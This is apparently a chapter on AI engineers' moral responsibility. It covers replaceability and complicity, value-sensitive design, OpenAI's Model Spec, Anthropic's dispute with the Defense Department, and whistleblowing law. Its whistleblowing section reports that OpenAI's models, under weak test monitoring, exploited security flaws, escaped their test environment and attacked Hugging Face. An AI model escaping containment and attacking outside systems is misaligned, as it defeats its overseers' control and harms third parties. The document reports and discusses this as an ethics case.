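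George knows who will replace him, but most engineers have to guess. Suppose that a labelling rule would leave 1,000 users seriously worse off. If the engineer refuses to build it, there is a 90 percent chance that the company finds an equally capable substitute to build it and a 10 percent chance that it drops the idea. Refusing lowers the expected number of people harmed from 1,000 to 900. In general, if *p* is the chance of an equal substitute and *H* is the harm, refusing prevents (1 − *p*) × *H* on average. People who excuse themselves by saying that someone else would do the work tend to treat a likely substitute as a certain one, but the excuse works only if *p* is exactly 1.

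Reducing a very large harm by a hundredth may be worth losing a job over, even if reducing a small one by a tenth may not be. How much harm the replacement would do also matters a great deal. If the replacement would do 20 percent more harm, refusing leads to an expected 1,080 people harmed (0.9 × 1,200), compared with 1,000 if the engineer takes the job. At a 90 percent chance of replacement, refusing and taking the job lead to equal expected harm when the replacement would do about 11 percent more. If the replacement is slower or less skilled, refusing does more good than in the simple calculation, and it may also encourage colleagues to refuse.

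Engineers shouldn't take their employer's word for how replaceable they are. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the ethicist Tricia Griffin says companies have an interest in treating AI developers as "replaceable cogs" who don't ask ethical questions that might cut into profits.

A related excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover discussed it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Some of them later feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd that this could make the raid acceptable. If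 a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person who does one has caused a hundredth of it. Each bandit has therefore taken a hundredth of a hundred lunches, or one lunch, as in the first raid.

"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 1975) describes a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers. The villagers lose their entire lunch, though no bandit takes a noticeable amount from any one of them. Much engineering work is similar. One engineer adjusts the notifications and another speeds up the replies, and each change adds a few seconds to the average conversation. Across a million users, those seconds add up to a lot of time.

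Glover's bandits are not replaceable, though. If one stays at home, every villager keeps one more bean. A bandit could combine the two excuses by pointing to a cousin waiting outside the village to take his place. Assigning him a share of the total harm doesn't answer this, because his staying at home might save no beans. He would have to estimate how likely the cousin is to step in.

### Taking part

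The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable without making any difference. One of his main cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part, and the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz held that the crew members were still accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally did their part in what the group was doing.

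Kutz's view explains why someone might feel implicated in a project that would have gone ahead without them, and why "they'd have managed without me" is a poor thing to say to a victim. It fits an engineer who joins a team whose stated aim is to keep users talking, but it fits less well when the harm is a side effect. The bomber crews were trying to destroy a city, whereas nobody at a companion app company is trying to make users lonelier. The view could be extended to side effects that the group foresees and accepts, but it would then also reach more distant contributors, such as whoever maintains the payroll system. Their work supports the project too, and it's not obvious where complicity should stop.

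The concept of complicity also gives little guidance about how much an engineer must sacrifice to avoid being complicit. The engineer who wrote the labelling rule may have a mortgage or a work visa. Those facts affect how harshly we should judge the decision to stay, but they don't change what the engineer took part in.

### Staying to improve the work

The danger of the work can also be a reason to take part. A careful engineer who does may be able to improve the product, and if all the careful engineers leave, careless ones will build it.

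In the example above, refusing left an expected 900 people harmed. Suppose that an engineer who stays has a one in four chance of persuading the team to adopt a rule that halves the harm. The expected number is then 875, so staying is slightly better. If the chance is only one in ten, the number is 950, and refusing is better. The choice therefore depends on how much influence the engineer has, which someone whose salary depends on staying is likely to overestimate. One rough check is to count how often in the past year an objection changed what the company released.

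An engineer who objects to a project can sometimes stop it by staying. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports an interview with an engineer whose team used computer vision to automate quality control. A client asked the team to track the movements of garment workers, which the client called "object tracking". She looked through the training videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have reported their breaks as time spent doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. If she had resigned on the first day, a colleague who had not watched the videos might have finished the job.

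Her success depended on colleagues who felt the same way. The client never learned why the work was slow and could take it to another supplier.

### "That isn't my job"

An engineer might accept all of this and still say that ethics is another department's responsibility. In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) say it is morally unjustifiable for individual AI developers to be central to the business but marginal as moral agents. They draw on two philosophers who studied what conduct a person's job can excuse.

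Arthur Applbaum examined adversary roles in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999). A defence lawyer may try to make a truthful witness look unreliable, which would be wrong in most other settings. The usual justification is that an opposing lawyer and a judge will correct the result. Applbaum doubted that a role can make an act morally permissible just by renaming it, since a deception is still a deception when we call it advocacy. He illustrated professional detachment with Charles-Henri Sanson, the Paris executioner who served Louis XVI and later beheaded him.

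An engineer whose only target is engagement has an even weaker excuse than the lawyer, because usually nobody in the company has the job of arguing just as hard for the user. If a safety team could test the labelling rule and block its release, the engineer would have a better reason to concentrate on engagement, but still shouldn't hide anything from that team.

The other philosopher is Alasdair MacIntyre, who imagined a railway official called J in a 1999 essay. Early in his career, J learns that his job is to schedule the trains and that their cargo is none of his business. Later the trains carry munitions, and then Jews on their way to extermination camps. J says afterwards that he did not know, and that it was not his responsibility to know. MacIntyre thought this defence failed, because people like J help maintain the habits that keep them from asking. To be moral agents, people have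 to see themselves as more than their roles, and they need other people who will question their judgement.

Griffin, Green and Welie conclude from existing studies that AI engineers see their responsibilities as extending beyond their role. But these engineers lack a community that would scrutinise their choices. This makes it harder for a conscientious engineer to work out what designing for social benefit requires, though they still have a duty to consider it.

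The duty does not require engineers to pay damages. In the Maastricht interview, Griffin says legal responsibility should lie with the companies that deploy a system, or their chief executives, while engineers should have to account for their choices. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Somebody set those parameters, but she says the public discussion never included the developers.

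### How engineers see their own responsibility

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was the job of someone outside their team. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes pipes that end up as gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual reality products for defence clients worked much closer to the users, and was relieved that programme managers stood between the users and the engineers.

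Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of splitting software into self-contained pieces so that nobody has to understand the whole. This is a sensible way to write code, but engineers who work this way also learn to treat everything outside their piece as someone else's concern. The engineers could see the harms when they stepped out of the role. One found it hard to answer when acquaintances asked whether his work helped drones kill people. Another wanted his employer to tell him where customers used his software and for what purpose.

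Companies disown responsibility in a similar way. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder notes that OpenAI denied responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, because it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor.

*The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) examines how engineers deal with ethical problems when they do notice them. Griffin interviewed 40 AI practitioners from around the world between February and October 2022. In the previous five years, 27 of them had been unsure of the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. When asked where they went or would go for help, 15 named colleagues, 11 named managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the community that the system affected, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

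Four of the 40 participants knew what was right but could not do it, and three of those four left their team or company. One participant had worked on a model that set credit limits for people with no credit history, and noticed that it gave women much lower limits than men. The participant's boss answered, "Ah, it is what it is." The accepted explanation was "It's the algorithm". This closely matches Nissenbaum's wording for her third barrier, blaming the computer.

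Both sets of interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, and neither sample was random. People who volunteer to talk about ethics with a researcher probably think about it more than most. The studies are good evidence of how engineers reason about responsibility, but we can't infer from them how common each attitude is, especially in today's frontier laboratories.

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, tested whether such attitudes affect what engineers intend to do. They randomly gave each of 263 computer programmers in the United States one of two short texts. In one, leading experts agreed that a programmer's role is mainly technical and that bias is a matter for others. In the other, the experts agreed that programmers share the responsibility for correcting it. The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent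 further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 to 7. Those who read that they shared responsibility averaged 5.36, against 4.72 for the others, a small to moderate effect.

Nearly all of the difference came from programmers who scored high on a measure of opposition to equality between social groups. They averaged 5.02 after the text that assigned them responsibility and 3.71 after the text that did not. The text made almost no difference to programmers who favoured equality, who averaged about 5.7 and 5.6 respectively.

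This is some evidence that telling engineers "it's not your job" discourages them from correcting bias. But the experiment had no neutral text, so it can't show whether that message lowered people's intentions or the other one raised them. The participants also answered right after reading what experts supposedly thought they should do, in a five-minute survey where promising to fix bias had no consequences for them. Someone who says they intend to correct bias may still not tell a manager that a launch should wait.

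Persuading engineers that they are responsible won't achieve much if they can't see what their work does or have nobody to tell. The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* is a reply to an essay that relied on programmers' moral habits, and the interviews give some support to its title. Thompson would make particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for arrangements likely to cause harm and either change them or recommend changes. If they failed to do so, it would be clear whom to blame. In an AI company, they could make sure that whoever wrote a labelling rule finds out what happened to the users. Thompson notes that such overseers must be independent and well informed, and that these requirements conflict, since much of what they need to know comes from friends inside the organisation.

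## What counts as socially beneficial, and who may decide

An engineer who accepts responsibility for a system's effects still has to decide which effects to aim for, even when told to benefit society. Suppose a company is building an AI tutor for a school district with 1,000 pupils, of whom 800 are keeping up with their class and 200 have fallen behind. The team can afford to build only one of three versions. A drill version picks whatever exercises raise test scores fastest. A discovery version lets pupils pursue questions that interest them. An access version runs on an old phone without an internet connection and concentrates on basic skills. The table gives invented figures for the points each version adds to a pupil's test score.

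| Version | Each pupil keeping up | Each pupil behind | Total for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 10 | 2 | 8,400 |
| Discovery | 5 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Access | 6 | 12 | 7,200 |

Someone who wants the greatest total welfare, whoever receives it, would choose the drill version if test points measured welfare, but they measure it badly. A test in June can't show whether a pupil will still be reading about volcanoes at forty. The discovery version produces more welfare if the interest it awakens is worth more over a lifetime than the drill version's 3.8 extra points per pupil, and nobody on the team knows whether it is.

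Others think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. On these figures, the access version is then better than the drill version if a point gained by a pupil who is behind counts more than 1.6 times as much as a point gained by one who is keeping up.

Respect for rights works differently because it limits how a company may produce a benefit. Suppose the drill version gets its results by watching pupils through the camera to see when their attention slips. Someone who thinks this violates the children's privacy would reject that version no matter how many points it added, and would then need another reason to choose between the two remaining versions.

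The company could also ask which version the people affected would endorse. Parents might want the drill version because universities look at scores, while pupils might prefer the discovery version. Either group might change its mind after hearing about the camera.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a system could follow, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A pupil who types "just give me the answer" has given an instruction, but the pupil's intention may be to finish before dinner, and their interest is in learning fractions. Gabriel favours principles that combine these elements. Because people's moral beliefs vary widely, he thinks the central task is to find fair principles they can all endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true ones.

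He explores three ways to find such principles. One is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. In the tutor's case, these might rule out the camera, but they don't help us choose between drilling and discovery.

Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The philosopher John Rawls, who devised this test, thought they would protect whoever is worst off, which here favours the access version. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their expected benefit. Someone with an 80 percent chance of being a pupil who keeps up can expect 8.4 points from the drill version and 7.2 from the access version, so they would choose the drill version.

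The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, as a vote does. Suppose parents, pupils and teachers have one vote each. Parents rank the versions drill, access, discovery; pupils rank them discovery, drill, access; and teachers rank them access, discovery, drill. A majority then prefers drill to access, another prefers access to discovery, and a third prefers discovery to drill, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result.

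### How much benefit developers owe

Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, which require or forbid particular acts, from imperfect duties, which require people to adopt a goal but leave them some freedom over how and how much to pursue it. The tutoring company has a perfect duty not to lie to parents about its results. If it has a duty to improve education, that duty is imperfect, so the company could meet it with the discovery version this year and a cheaper product next year. John Stuart Mill added that no particular person has a right to have an imperfect duty performed, so a family without a laptop can't complain that the company wronged them by helping somebody else.

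A company that never let public benefit affect its decisions would breach even an imperfect duty, though no single decision would be a breach. This makes a breach hard to prove, since the company can always say that the benefits will come later.

Some philosophers would say that producing benefits is often supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. J. O. Urmson's example in *Saints and Heroes* (1958) was a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, which nobody could have demanded of him. But the comparison fits only companies that sacrifice a great deal. If the access version would cost the tutoring company one percent of its revenue, building it isn't heroic. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people must prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. That would make building the access version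 a duty even at a high cost, though not a duty specific to developers.

An imperfect duty seems the most that one can defend for a developer that has promised nothing. But if the company won its contract by promising to help pupils who had fallen behind, the district can demand that it do so, and delivering the discovery version would break that promise.

### Nobody elected the engineers

An engineer may be right about which tutor is best and still lack the authority to impose it. An engineer who decides that curiosity matters more than test scores in effect makes education policy for the district, and parents can't vote the engineer out. This objection becomes more serious as more people use a product. It also applies to all efforts to steer AI toward the good of society, because engineers who do this exercise power that the people affected never gave them.

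One reply is that designers can't avoid choosing. The tutor has to pick the next exercise somehow, and even a menu of options has a default that most people will leave alone. An engineer who declines to think about values will still build some in, probably whichever are easiest to measure. This reply is correct, but it establishes only that somebody must choose, not that the engineer may choose alone.

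Developers could therefore give the people affected a say. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for more people to take part in decisions about AI, for five reasons. First, he thinks the calls are poorly grounded because they don't answer a real demand for legitimacy. A textbook publisher also influences what children learn, and few people think it needs a vote. Second, wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, such as the school board in this example. Third, it takes time and money, which creates new injustices. The parents who come to an evening meeting about the tutor are those with free evenings, and they may not include the families who share one old phone. Fourth, participants can be morally short-sighted, and might approve the camera because it works. Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that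 lead people to ask for it. For example, a pupil whom the tutor has wrongly marked as a cheat needs somebody to correct the record.

None of this gives engineers the authority to decide what counts as socially beneficial. Himmelreich would make the public agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic, which would move that choice further from engineers.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that look plausible but they consider misconceived. Himmelreich's point about cost seems to count mainly against participation that companies organise badly, since a company can pay parents for their time and question them by phone. The point about duplication depends on what existing institutions can do. A school board can refuse to buy the tutor, but it usually can't change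 what the tutor optimises.

People also use "democratising AI" to mean giving more people access to the tools. That is a different aim, since a pupil with free access to the tutor has no more say over its design than one who pays. *Democratising AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that unlimited access may be undesirable when someone could repurpose a tool to discover toxins for chemical weapons.

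A more modest duty is to preserve other people's ability to decide. The tutoring company could publish what its product optimises, let the district change that setting, and let schools take their records with them if they leave. An engineer can do all this without knowing whether curiosity matters more than scores. The company must still decide whether the school, the parent or the child controls the setting. And if a district wants to switch on the camera, preserving its ability to decide conflicts with protecting the pupils.

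### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method for finding out whose values a product affects while its makers can still change it. Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s. It combines conceptual work on who and what matters, empirical work with real people, and technical work on the product's features. The team building the tutor could proceed like this:

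1. List the direct stakeholders, who use the tutor, and the indirect stakeholders, whom it affects anyway. Pupils and teachers are direct stakeholders. A brother who appears on camera is an indirect one.
2. Write down what each group could gain or lose, and name the value involved, such as privacy or fairness.
3. Define each value precisely enough to tell when a design violates it. Fairness could mean equal gains for all pupils or a smaller gap between them.
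4. Interview and observe the stakeholders. Pupils may say that they want hard problems and then skip them.
5. Work out which features support or undermine each value. A public league table may motivate the pupils at the top and humiliate those at the bottom.
6. Change the design, try it out, and go back to an earlier step if a new group or problem turns up.

The most useful part of the method is probably its attention to indirect stakeholders. In one of Friedman's projects, workers in windowless offices got large screens showing a live view of the plaza outside. Her team questioned the people walking across the plaza as well as the workers.

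The method's known weakness is that it can reveal conflicting values, such as parents wanting scores and pupils wanting freedom, but includes no moral theory for choosing between them. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made this criticism in 2011, pointing out that what stakeholders value isn't necessarily what a design ought to promote. IEEE 7000, a technical standard, turns a similar procedure into an engineering process.

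Friedman's group has a partial answer, which Jessica Miller and colleagues described in 2007. The team surveys stakeholders, drops features that even a fairly small share of them strongly oppose, and favours features that many of them want. That would probably eliminate the camera. But if 15 percent were enough to block a feature, a determined minority of parents whose children are keeping up could also block the access version, which would do the most for the 200 pupils who are behind. The company sets the threshold, so it still makes the decision, though with better information.

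### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI makes such choices for a far larger public in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

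Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI divides authority into layers. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build applications on the models direct those applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A tutoring company could therefore tell the model not to give away answers, and a pupil couldn't override that instruction.

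OpenAI can say in its defence that this arrangement leaves most choices to other people. It defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the modest duty described above. Publishing the document also lets outsiders compare the company's aims with what its models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

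A critic can answer that helping to shape a document is different from deciding what goes into it, and that OpenAI still has the final say on the boundaries. How much this matters depends on the boundary. A ban on helping someone make a chemical weapon protects people who never agreed to the risk, and a company doesn't need a public vote to refuse to endanger them. It has a weaker claim to set limits for everyone where reasonable people disagree, such as on how frankly a model should discuss religion.

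The five values probably pass Gabriel's test of wide endorsement, partly because they are so general. They are less helpful when they conflict, as honesty and care can when a struggling pupil asks whether she will fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. He also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese-language report that cites Reuters, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully meet the new text and that it is exploring new training methods.

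### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has a much better claim to act for the public than a tutoring company or its customers do, so its dispute with Anthropic is a hard test for a developer that wants to set limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts.

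American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see directly how the Department used the model.

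In the autumn of 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

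In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for refusing (Amodei, 2026). He said that today's systems aren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. Some forms of that surveillance are legal, he said, only because the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei accepted that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the change.

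The government's argument was about who decides. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Common Dreams called the request "simple, commonsense" and said that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court in Washington. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to voters.

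The legitimacy objection applies here too, with more force against one of Anthropic's reasons than the other. A manufacturer is well placed to say that its product isn't fit for a purpose, but Anthropic has no more authority than anybody else to decide whether Americans should accept mass surveillance. Still, declining to help with something takes less authority than forbidding it. Anthropic didn't prevent the government from conducting surveillance, and Hegseth told the company that the Department had many other vendors. If every capable supplier refused together, they would come closer to making policy. Voters also can't easily hold the government accountable for surveillance they don't know about.

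The best evidence for a veto is Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander who needs a company's permission mid-operation has a legitimate complaint. But the exception would have loosened a restriction, and the Department could have refused to sign any contract containing that restriction.

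The courts have disagreed about the government's response to Anthropic's limits, not about whether those limits were wise. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government was free to choose its own AI vendor but had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government over a parallel designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block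 US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the September decision lets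 the Department continue removing Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work.

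## Objecting, refusing and disclosing

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, it had other customers and could afford lawyers. An engineer who thinks an employer's design is wrong has less to fall back on. Suppose someone at a companion-app company believes that a labelling rule like Chai's is harming users. They could:

- object internally, by telling a manager, a safety team or the board of directors;
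- refuse the task but keep the job, if the company lets them;
- resign, which ends their own part in the work but also removes a critic;
- protest collectively, for example with a petition or a walkout;
- disclose what they know to an authority, such as a regulator or a member of a legislature; or
- disclose it to the public, usually through a journalist.

Disclosure to an authority or the public is whistleblowing in the usual sense, although some researchers also count reports to people inside the organisation.

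People often try several of these responses in turn. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers from 15 industries. Half first reported inside their organisation, but more than 80 percent made their last report outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent damaged their career prospects; the ranges reflect gaps in the records. The sample contains only well-known cases in which the report had some effect, so it can't show how often reporting works.

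Some engineers already have a written duty to report dangers to outside authorities. If someone overrules a member of the US National Society of Professional Engineers in a way that endangers life or property, the member must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". It is often unclear which authority an engineer who works on chatbots should notify.

### When an engineer may or must go public

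Whistleblowing needs a justification because it has costs for other people. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, points out that the employee has usually promised confidentiality and that colleagues may lose their jobs. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a set of conditions, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

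1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. having got nowhere with them, they have tried every channel inside the company, up to the board.

They are obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

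These conditions suit a product whose fault an inspector can test for. *Engineering Ethics* recounts how Salvador Castro, an engineer at the medical firm Air-Shields, found a dangerous flaw in an infant incubator. The company could have fixed it easily and cheaply but chose not to, and fired Castro when he threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration.

The conditions are harder to apply to the security warnings at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from 29 September, describes how two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge their abilities or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. According to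 the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Suppose the two employees had consulted De George's conditions when they received that reply. A capable model that nobody is watching could do serious harm, though they couldn't have said to whom. They had told their superiors but had not yet tried the board. Their emails proved that they had given a warning, but an impartial observer would also have needed proof that the monitoring was inadequate, and OpenAI could have answered that nothing had gone wrong. Better evidence came later. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.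 Even with that evidence, the employees could hardly have shown that a newspaper story would make the company change its tests. De George would therefore have permitted them to go public once the board had failed to act, but would not have required it.

That seems too lenient, given what was at stake. The philosopher Michael Davis argued that this kind of theory doesn't fit what whistleblowers do. It treats disclosure as a duty to prevent harm when the personal sacrifice is bearable, but many whistleblowers suffer terribly, some expose wrongdoing that harms nobody in particular, and many fail to prevent anything. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the *Challenger* disaster after the space shuttle had exploded. Davis held that the duty comes from complicity. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* summarises his view as holding that members of an organisation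 should disclose its wrongdoing if they would otherwise be complicit in it, whatever the consequences of the wrongdoing.

Kline (2006) replies in *On complicity theory* that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. Kline also argues that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers even though disclosure can lead to job losses and reduce shareholder value. The aim of preventing harm easily explains this. The complicity theory also doesn't cover bystanders. An OpenAI accountant who came across the test results would not have been complicit in the tests, but would still have had a reason to speak.

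A better solution is to keep De George's aim of preventing harm but require different levels of proof depending on whom the engineer tells. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the engineer is right about a danger to 1,000 people, and a 20 percent chance that a regulator who hears about it will prevent the harm. Telling the regulator then spares 20 people on average. If the engineer is wrong, a confidential inquiry takes up some staff time, whereas a false newspaper story could ruin the company. Reasonable belief should therefore be enough for a report to a regulator, and De George's stricter test fits disclosure to the press better.

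*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives another reason for a lower standard with AI. Experts disagree about the risks, and their nature and timing may be very hard to determine in advance, so a rule that demands proof of a specific danger could keep people quiet until it is too late. A requirement to try every internal channel first can also take too long to meet when a launch is a week away. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* relaxes this requirement to only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and the engineer's own safety.

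### Protests at Google and OpenAI

The best-known collective protest by AI workers was against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Many Google employees learned only in early 2018 that their company was working on it. More than 3,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons.

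The protesters had some advantages. Google's rivals were eager to hire its engineers, the contract was worth little next to the company's advertising revenue, and newspapers were covering the story. Even so, they didn't stop Maven, which the Department continued with other contractors. Google's promise didn't last either. In February 2025 the company deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. It had written the list itself, so it needed nobody's permission to change it. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, after employees held sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, it fired dozens of them and kept the contract.

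The early disputes at OpenAI were about whether people could speak at all. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

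In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they worried about were mostly not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The last request is close to De George's conditions for permissible whistleblowing.

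Press attention got Kokotajlo's terms changed within weeks, but those terms were embarrassing and easy to drop. The employees who later wrote emails about security wanted better monitoring, which was harder to grant because it might have delayed a release, and being free to write the emails didn't help them get it.

### Legal protection

American law protects whistleblowers in government better than those in private companies, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, even though private companies build most of the large models. Most state whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. An engineer who reports that a chatbot is making lonely people lonelier may therefore have no protection, because that harm may be legal.

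California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, goes somewhat further. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

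However, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The two OpenAI employees might have qualified if security testing was their job, but the engineer at the companion app almost certainly would not.

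The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people, covering current and former employees and contractors at any company. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, as long as they reasonably believed they were right. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and superiors, but doesn't mention the press. Someone who lost their job for reporting could get it back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

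The bill's rules on proof may matter as much as its penalties. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from a law for aviation workers. Employees would have to show only that their warning contributed to their dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

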